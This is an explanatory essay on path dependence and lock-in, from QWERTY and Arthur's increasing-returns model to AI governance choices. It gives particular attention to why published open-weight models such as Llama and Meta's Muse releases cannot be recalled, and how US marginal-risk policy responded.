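# Which early AI governance and industry choices became entrenched and which stayed reversible

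## How early choices become hard to reverse

AI governance is the laws, company policies, technical standards and public institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. Between 2015 and 2024, AI companies wrote their founding charters, decided whether to publish their models or keep them in-house, and promised to test for dangerous abilities. Governments restricted exports of advanced chips, wrote the first rules for the largest models and founded institutes to examine them. By December 2026, people had tried to undo many of these choices. Some attempts failed, some succeeded, and some changed the substance but kept the old name.

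An earlier choice can change the cost or likelihood of later options, so that the order of events matters. This is usually called *path dependence*. Economists took up the idea in the 1980s and debated it for decades, mostly using the layout of typewriter keyboards as their example.

### The keyboard

The economic historian Paul David started the argument in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still begins with QWERTY when nothing in a computer needs it to. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so over six years Sholes rearranged an alphabetical layout by trial and error to make the jams rarer. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Its mechanics finished the layout and moved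 the R into the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

QWERTY was not yet a likely winner. Perhaps 5,000 such machines existed in the United States when the 1880s began. Rival makers soon did away with typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. Two of them sold an "Ideal" keyboard with the home row DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, and within another decade the main makers of machines without typebars were offering it too.

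David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remingtons. A machine was worth buying only if typists knew its layout, and a layout was worth learning only if offices owned the machines, so each new QWERTY typist or machine strengthened the case for the other. Manufacturers adapted their machines to typists because they could fit a different keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits.

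David borrowed a model from probability theory, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same color. If the urn holds *r* red and *b* black balls, the chance that the next draw is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), so every red draw makes further red draws more likely. The first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it can settle at any value, depending largely on the early draws. Keyboards follow a more extreme version, in which the pull toward the leader grows without limit as it gains users. The economist Brian Arthur and two coauthors had proved that in such a process one color's share approaches 100%, though nobody can predict which color.

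This leads to *lock-in*, in which each user's *switching cost*, the burden of moving to an alternative, exceeds what that user would gain by moving alone, even if everyone would gain by moving together. Railways are another case. According to the EH.net encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, a track gauge outlasts every piece of equipment that runs on it, and new lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they join, even when their engineers preferred another. *Irreversible* is a stronger word that describes a choice nobody can realistically undo. Typists can retrain, which is why David wrote only of "quasi-irreversibility." David also called it an open empirical question how much of the world works like the keyboard.

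### Persistence and error

David's claim that the industry had standardized on the *wrong* system drew criticism. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains how the two economists reached that conclusion.

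David had relied on wartime US Navy tests in which typists who switched to Dvorak supposedly earned back the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy of the Navy report with a Dvorak society. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, who gained 75 percent in speed, and 18 on QWERTY, who gained 28 percent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Earle Strong, who later tested the two keyboards for the US government, reported that Dvorak himself had run the Navy experiment.

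Strong's own test, in the 1950s, was better controlled. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak just to recover their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The test is limited evidence about which layout is better, because everyone in it had learned QWERTY first. The slow recovery measures a switching cost, which David's account predicts. The ergonomic studies are better evidence, and they found differences of only a few percentage points. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, list the layout's inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article entrenched. The keyboard still shows how a standard can persist, but it is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad one.

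Liebowitz and Margolis's 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In each, an action changes what people can choose later. The degrees differ in whether another action would have brought greater total benefits, discounted to the date of the choice, and whether people could have known this at the time. In first-degree path dependence, no other action would have been better, so the persistence is harmless, as when someone always parts their hair on the left because they once did. In second-degree path dependence, a better action existed but nobody could have known it then. The result is regrettable and costly to change, though Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider it inefficient in any meaningful sense. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people knew of a better and feasible option, or had the means to recognize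 it, and did not take it.

VHS's win over Beta in the videotape market could in principle fit any of these categories. It was harmless if the formats were equally good, an unforeseeable error if Beta's advantages showed up only after VHS had won, and an avoidable error if most buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that the others did too. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS was not inferior. They expect avoidable errors to be rare, since anyone who spots one can profit by fixing it. They also count the cost of getting everybody to switch together, so in their view, if organizing the switch costs more than it yields, no better option existed in the first place. That comes close to defining the problem away, but the classification is a useful warning that a choice can be very hard to undo and still have been a good one.

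### Steering early, knowing little

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can redirect it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories and careers depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the same year that people have the most room for choice the very first time they introduce a technique. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, applies Winner's passage to early US Senate hearings on AI.

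*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, adopts the phrase "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific assessment. The dilemma is that AI rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their historical case. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Early warnings included a 1976 article in a computing journal that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris,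 but the weaknesses remained. As the network passed from the Defense Department to commercial use, many more parties gained a stake in it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had become locked in by 2002.

The case only partly fits Collingridge. People knew about the problem in 1976, so the episode looks more like an avoidable error than one caused mainly by ignorance. Later improvement was also possible. From the mid-1990s engineers added encryption on top of the old protocols, and most web traffic now uses it. The cost estimates are doubtful too, because Bommasani and colleagues put the damage at millions of dollars a year in one sentence and consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP in the next, which would be more than $200 billion. The case still supports a narrower lesson, that the original designers could have built security in for far less than their successors paid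 to add it.

### Why political institutions persist

Markets have some means of correcting a bad standard, because a rival can raise money on the promise of a better one. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics mostly lacks such means. Pierson uses "path dependence" narrowly, to mean that each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely because changing course becomes harder.

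Several features of politics make early choices hard to reverse. Few people can opt out of a law the way an unhappy employee can change employers. Organizations build skills and relationships around a rule, so they stand to lose if it is repealed. Whoever holds authority can use it to rewrite other rules in their own favor. And because politics has nothing like a price to reveal failure, a mistaken policy can look fine for years.

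Reversing course also does harm now, while the benefits come later, usually to someone else. Pierson gives the example of David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. People who write rules also make them hard to change on purpose. They know that their opponents may hold office next, so they create *veto holders*, persons or bodies whose consent any change requires. Amending the US Constitution takes several supermajorities, and some European Union decisions need every member state's consent. Such rules often bind the people who wrote them as well.

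Pierson acknowledges that governments can make early choices easier to reverse, because a government can order everyone to switch at once and a market cannot. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, where switching costs were low and the difficulty lay in getting everyone to move together. Even so, the switch was only partial, and British road signs still use miles.

### Change without repeal

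So far a choice either holds or falls. Plenty of institutions do neither. The British Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords and never did. Instead a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most hereditary peers around 2000. An assembly of aristocrats became, of all things, a defender of civil liberties. The example comes from Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, who distinguish four ways in which institutions change:

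- Displacement: new rules replace old ones, as when market institutions in China gradually crowd out state-controlled ones.
- Layering: someone adds new rules alongside the old, such as a voucher option in a system of neighborhood schools.
- Drift: the rules stay put while their surroundings move, as in Japan, where the ruling party neglected to reassign parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities.
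- Conversion: people put the same rules or body to a new use, as the YMCA went from a religious mission to a general community organization.

Which of these to expect depends on whether defenders of the status quo can block a change and how much discretion a rule leaves to those who apply it. Where defenders have strong vetoes, challengers add layers to rules that leave little discretion, while rules that leave more tend to drift. Where vetoes are weak, challengers displace rules that leave little discretion and convert those that leave more. Conversion can also strengthen a rule. In 1964 the US Congress made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak more or less by design, but its officials and civil rights groups brought cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the country developed one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

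Mahoney and Thelen argue that stability takes continuing work and that a path does not sustain itself. The people who benefit from an arrangement have to keep mobilizing support for it and winning disputes over what it means. If this is right, any finding that a choice has become entrenched should specify the period it applies to.

### Four verdicts

Four words describe the state of each AI choice as of December 2026.

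A choice is *entrenched* if it has survived a serious attempt, or a strong incentive, to reverse it. The evidence has to show that there was pressure, such as a lawsuit, a bill, a hostile new government, or a large financial reward for dropping the commitment, and that people behaved much the same afterward as before.

A choice counts as *reversed* only if someone withdrew the text that established it and the practice stopped. If a government repeals a rule but companies keep following it because their customers expect them to, the choice has not been reversed.

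A choice is *kept in form only* when its name, document or body survives but what it requires or does has changed. To show this, one has to compare a specific duty or activity in the year of the choice with what it is now. Layering, drift and conversion can all lead to this outcome if they go far enough, and how far is enough is sometimes a judgment call.

A choice is *untested* if it still stands but nobody has had a strong reason to undo it. This verdict is the hardest to support because it rests on the absence of a challenge. Pierson, drawing on an older debate about hidden power, notes that when one side is much stronger, its opponents may never bother to fight. A lack of opposition can therefore mean that people didn't care or that they expected to lose. A practical test is to look for someone who stood to gain from a reversal and had the means to attempt it. If there was no such person,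 the choice is untested, however secure it looks.

Text, practice and effects need separate judgments because one can change while another stays the same. The equal employment commission's founding statute could stay weak while enforcement grew strong. In Japan, the allocation of seats stayed the same while the weight of a city vote shrank. Effects are the hardest to judge because other causes also produce them. A company that tests its models more carefully than it did in 2022 may be keeping a promise, obeying a law or worrying about lawsuits, and only the first is evidence that the promise held.

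The oldest choice in this record is eleven years old and the newest is two. QWERTY took about twenty years from Remington's first machines to become dominant, and the House of Lords changed over most of a century, so surviving one challenge in two years is weak evidence that a rule is entrenched. The selection is also skewed. People remember choices that lasted or collapsed in public and forget pledges that companies quietly stopped mentioning, so the share of entrenched choices in any such list is a poor estimate of the share among all choices. We can also learn little about how rules survive opposition from a rule nobody opposed. Finally, people made and reversed the choices throughout this period, so the record doesn't show how lock-in by much more capable AI systems would work.

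The table lists the choices under review. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies.

| Choice | Year | Who made it | What reversal would mean |
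|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | 2015 | OpenAI's founders | The nonprofit loses both its legal control and its actual say over the business |
| PyTorch as a common software framework for building models | 2016–17 | Facebook's AI researchers, then its users | Developers move their code and habits to another framework |
| List of AI uses Google would not pursue, weapons among them | 2018 | Google | Google drops the list and takes on such work |
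| The exam-style test MMLU as a yardstick for language models | 2020 | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, then the companies that reported scores | Developers stop reporting the score and stop steering by it |
| Export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China | 2022 | US Commerce Department | The department withdraws the rules and the chips sell freely |
| Release of Llama 2 as an open-weight model | 2023 | Meta | Meta withdraws the model and the copies already downloaded go out of use |
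| White House voluntary commitments on testing and security | 2023 | Seven AI companies and the Biden administration | The companies disown the commitments and stop the work they promised |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework | 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic withdraws the policy and releases models without its checks |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, with power to elect directors | 2023 | Anthropic | The trust loses that power, on paper and in the boardroom |
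| Reporting duty above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations | 2023 | President Biden, by executive order | The duty lapses and US rule-makers stop using the number |
| AI Safety Institutes in the UK and the US | 2023 | The two governments | The governments close them and official testing of models ends |
| Stricter EU duties above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations | 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Lawmakers delete the threshold and regulators stop selecting models by it |
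| Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks | 2024 | Sixteen AI companies | The companies withdraw their frameworks and stop following them |

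## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Meta cannot reverse its 2023 release of Llama 2 because it has no way to get every downloaded copy out of use. It can change its policy of publishing model weights at any time, and has done so. Developers who build on the weights can also switch to another company's model at short notice. People who call open release irreversible are right about the weights, but they often wrongly apply the claim to the policy or to developers' choice of model.

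### After the download

A language model's abilities lie in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through an interface, the company can cut off a customer, patch the model or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model on free software without the company's knowledge.

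Users mirror such a file by posting identical copies on other sites or sharing them over peer-to-peer networks. They fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, which changes the numbers. They also compress it by storing each number less precisely. Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, so it takes up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits. The company Unsloth offers compressed copies on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models, under the title *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

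Some users merge models. If models A and B descend from the same parent, averaging their parameters one by one often gives a working model with some of the skills of both:

θ_merged = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

Here θ is a model's full list of parameters, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the mix. If A's developer later withdraws A, the merged model still works.

A takedown notice covers one item on one host. Hosts can find exact copies by comparing the digital fingerprints of files, but fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model changes its fingerprint, and notices don't reach copies on private hard drives. The legal basis for a notice is also uncertain. Copyright protects human authorship, and an automated process produces the weights, so lawyers disagree about whether anyone owns a copyright in them.

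The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after it was withdrawn. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image collection used to train the model included child sexual abuse material. It urged hosts to stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had posted the model on Hugging Face, deleted it in August 2024, but other users put up a mirror on the same site.

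Licenses have more effect, but only on people whom the developer can find and sue. The Llama 2 license required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A large competitor would probably have obeyed, but someone planning fraud would have ignored the license. Many developers have also given up the legal power to recall their models. OpenAI released its open models of 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, whose copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

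### Release policies in both directions

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to release a language model cautiously. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before the full release, two graduate students from Brown University published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The delay therefore allowed nine months for study but kept a model of this kind from the public for only about six.

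When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it offered access only through an API, partly because it could restrict access to a hosted model if harmful uses appeared but could not do so for a model it had already published. A company that hosts a model can also still publish it later.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It took a middle course between keeping the weights private and releasing them to everyone, giving them to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a peer-to-peer link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub about a script that downloaded the files. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, software that ran a compressed LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford group had fine-tuned the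 smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The group soon took its public demo offline, citing costs and safety, but it had already published its method and others had copied it.

In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks of releasing its LLaMA model. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, including commercial users. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was Meta's best model. Zuckerberg argued that openness cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business.

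OpenAI and Meta then switched positions on open weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. That August OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, and in April 2026 Meta launched the proprietary Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

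He partly kept the promise. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of laptop-sized models, with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg arguing that the United States needs open models to compete with China's. Meta also said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and did so on October 15, according to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the makers of the PyTorch software framework, confirms that users can fine-tune it.

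By then Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier the company had launched two stronger ones, which it offers through its own interface (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). A low-cost model followed in November, and TrustList's software directory lists it as proprietary (*Muse Ember*, 2026).

| Meta model | Launch | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Yes |
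| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Ember | November 9, 2026 | No |

Meta calls these releases open source, a label Dent (2026) put in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. The usual definition of open-source AI requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases provided it.

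OpenAI and Meta now have much the same policy. Each keeps its best models behind an interface and publishes a weaker one. OpenAI has added an open line to a closed business, the kind of change Mahoney and Thelen call layering. Meta has retreated from its 2024 practice of publishing its strongest model, which had set it apart. It still publishes weights and argues for openness, so its release policy is *kept in form only*. Meta could reverse this with its next launch, because it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

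### What persists

Downloads are the usual but rough measure of how widely people use an open model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated software test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a bank that copies a model once and runs it for years adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicate requests removed, because the public counts are less precise.

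Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Chinese models took the lead only in late July 2025. They also counted *derivatives*, new models that users make from an existing one, based on the parent model each uploader names. Chinese models were the parents of 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. Chinese companies made these gains while the United States was restricting their access to advanced chips.

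The models that developers most often build on have changed repeatedly. The French company Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's Llama for 44 percent in August 2024, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 69 percent in February 2026. Switching is easy because many tools accept either Llama or Qwen and, unlike a QWERTY typist's skill, a developer's skill in fine-tuning one mostly carries over to the other. Developers have kept building on downloadable weights through every change of leader, including the year in which Meta drifted away from them.

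*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 percent of the 2026 scientific papers that relied on a single model family used open-weight models. Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that open-weight use.

Hugging Face (2026) published more recent totals in its fall report on November 30. The platform holds more than 3 million public models, and more than 170,000 of them derive from Qwen, according to *Hugging Face报告* ("Hugging Face report," 2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Qwen team claims over 300,000 derivatives, a figure Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. The same article cites an August report in which Hugging Face counted 3 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta over six months. Lambert and Brand found fewer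 than a billion for Qwen over its whole life to March, probably because they filter out suspicious spikes and leave out several kinds of model, but Qwen leads in both counts.

Meta's 227 million downloads are the clearest evidence of persistence, because Glimmer was only four days old when the report came out and most of the downloads must have been of older files. Lifetime totals can never fall, so the 31 million downloads of the smallest Llama 2 do not show that anyone still wants it. New derivatives are better evidence than lifetime totals. Lambert and Brand found that Llama was still the parent of about a tenth of them in early 2026, after a year in which Meta had released little.

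Llama did much worse where users choose a model for each request. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, and Lambert and Brand used its monthly figures for the ten busiest open models. Llama's share of the text these models processed fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Llama model made the top ten.

### Do old weights stop mattering?

This collapse supports a serious reply to the worry about irreversibility. On this view, obsolescence has the same effect as a recall, only more slowly, because people stop wanting the old model. OpenAI spent much of 2019 worrying about GPT-2, but today a person who wanted to mass-produce deceptive text would have no reason to choose it.

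*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day that a public closed model reached the open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Llama 3.1's largest version was 71 days behind when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo had come out two days earlier, replacing Muse Spark Open, which had been the best American open model for less than seven weeks. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is wider.

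Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months from a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If the closed frontier doubles that length every *d* months and an open model is *m* months behind, the frontier can handle tasks 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla put *d* at 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. Published weights do not improve by themselves, so *m* grows by one each month, and a year after release the ratio is about 8. If the frontier is moving faster than Mozilla estimated, old weights fall behind sooner.

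The formula describes relative ability, and the reply works for harms that depend on it, as hacking partly does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on an index of cyber abilities compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached half a year earlier. That gap gives defenders with closed models time to look for flaws and repair them before attackers can download the same ability. But the head start doesn't protect a hospital that never installs the repairs, and an old model that can exploit a flaw stays dangerous for as long as somebody runs software with that flaw.

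For other harms, how a model compares with newer ones hardly matters. An image model that can produce a convincing fake nude of a classmate is no less harmful to that classmate when a better model comes out. Similarly, a model that could lead a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would still be able to do so after better models appeared, so protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Outdated models also remain useful to people who want privacy more than ability, such as a stalker or fraudster who may prefer a mediocre model on a private computer to an excellent one whose provider keeps records.

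Developers can also improve old weights through further training. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on the written reasoning of its own R1 model. The result reasoned much better than the original, and Lambert and Brand still list it among the most downloaded models of its size. An assessment of a model at release can therefore understate what people will later do with it.

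Stronger open models from DeepSeek and other companies pushed Llama out of OpenRouter's rankings, and they are just as impossible to recall. Llama's obsolescence therefore did not reduce what anyone can download. Mozilla found in August 2026 that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, this time counting closed ones, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

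### Marginal risk and American policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists developers' inability to rescind access or monitor use among the distinctive features of open models. It argues that the right test for a release is *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. A cautious person might still want strong evidence of safety before allowing a release that nobody can take back.

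Their method is to name a specific threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then look for evidence that open models make things worse. The last two steps are to assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against and to state the remaining uncertainty. They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of these steps, so the research could not establish the added risk either way. In two cases they analyzed themselves, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

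The argument for judging open models by the risk they add corrected a real fault in the debate, since a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia adds little danger. Its weak point is the baseline. If each new open model adds only a small risk compared with the best one already available, every release passes the test, but after twenty releases the total increase may be large, with no single decision to blame. Because releases cannot be recalled, each one raises the baseline permanently. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported a possible small gain in biology, and the result helped OpenAI decide to publish. This test was more demanding than most developers run, but earlier releases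 had still set its baseline. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

The US government took up the marginal-risk test in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for advice on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received 332 public comments before publishing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that July. The agency considered restricting the weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time" because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

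Monitoring was supposed to include tracking how far open models lagged behind closed ones, so that officials could see a dangerous ability in a closed model and act before it became downloadable. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also warned that evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released a model with the ability in question. This is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, because an open release cannot be corrected later, even slowly and at great expense.

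President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models, which was closer to the third course. Some government testing continued, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But most of the lag estimates above come from private researchers and from organizations that promote open models, and the government has announced no rule for how it would respond if the lag fell to a certain number of days.

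After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that officials were considering a ban on cybersecurity grounds, and that downloadable weights could make one nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of copies on private computers, but few people own hardware that can run the largest models. Meta says Muse Spark Open needs two of Apple's top desktop machines, and most users of models that size go through a hosting company. The government could never delete the files, but it could stop American hosts and large firms from offering or using a Chinese model. This would reverse much of the model's commercial use, though it would hurt companies that had come to rely on it.

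The US government decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's September account. In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). This would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Airbnb replied that it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers. Two Republican House committee chairs have opened an investigation into companies' use of Chinese models.

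American tolerance of open weights has survived one serious challenge, so it is weakly entrenched. That challenge was mostly about models' country of origin, and no administration has yet had to decide whether to stop an American company from publishing weights because of what the model could do.

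## Benchmarks and software platforms with self-reinforcing adoption

Developers could switch easily from Llama to Qwen because their tools and skills carried over. Other choices in AI become more attractive as more people make them. A programming platform gains libraries as it gains users, and a *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing models, is more informative when everyone reports a score on it. Early adopters' choices can then determine what later adopters choose. An economic model from the 1980s shows the conditions under which this happens.

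### Arthur's model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analyzed two technologies, A and B, that compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers have a taste for A and half for B. Each buys once and keeps the purchase. A buyer's payoff is a private preference plus *r* points for every earlier buyer of the same technology:

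payoff from A = a + r·n_A

payoff from B = b + r·n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of A and B, and a and b are the buyer's private values for each. Suppose each group values its favorite at 10 points and the other technology at 0, and *r* is 0.5. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead, n_A − n_B, is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. A buyer who prefers B gets 0.5·n_A from choosing A and 10 + 0.5·n_B from choosing B, so A becomes the better choice once its lead exceeds 20. From then on both groups choose A and the lead can only grow. Likewise, both groups choose B once it leads by more than 20.

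One of the two must eventually win. If indifferent buyers follow their taste, the market locks in when either leads by 21, which takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 buyers. When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (21 + *d*)/42, which is 50 percent at the start and 74 percent at a lead of 10.

After lock-in, small incentives don't change what buyers choose. When A leads by 40 buyers, even a buyer who prefers B gets 10 points more from A, so a 5-point subsidy for B is too small, and the subsidy required rises by half a point with each new buyer. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the argument, describes the policymaker's position as a razor's edge, because a subsidy large enough to work will drive out the leader instead.

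The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same taste, and technology A gives each buyer 10 points plus 0.1 per earlier buyer, while B gives 4 plus 0.3. The first buyer takes A and so does everyone after, although B would have given each new buyer more once it had more than 30 users. This calculation shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Arthur's example in 1983 was QWERTY, which he described as "manifestly inefficient." An online restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, still lists QWERTY and VHS as markets that locked in the inferior product. The evidence Liebowitz and Margolis assembled supports neither example.

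The argument depends mostly on two assumptions, one of which is that the bonus keeps growing. If it stopped at 8 points, it could never outweigh a 10-point preference, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. Arthur recognized this and gave the example of a technology that people have finished learning how to improve.

Lock-in also requires that buyers be unable to switch together. In the model, buyers are small and choose separately, and nobody owns A or B or sets its price. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts resolve many such effects in real markets, since an owner can, for example, sell cheaply to early users. But owners may prefer lock-in. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, *Coordination and Lock-In*, concludes that dominant firms often profit from keeping their products incompatible with competitors' products, and that entry is hard once a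 market has tipped. It favors policies that encourage compatibility.

### Nvidia's CUDA

Nvidia designed its graphics processors, or GPUs, for video games. In 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers run other computations on them but works only on Nvidia's chips. Programmers have since written many CUDA routines for the operations neural networks need, engineers have built careers on tuning them, and Nvidia supplies tools for finding bugs and bottlenecks. A company that moves to another chip has to replace the routines, retrain the engineers and do without some of the tools.

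Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They write in the PyTorch framework, which calls CUDA routines when the program runs on an Nvidia chip, so they still depend on CUDA.

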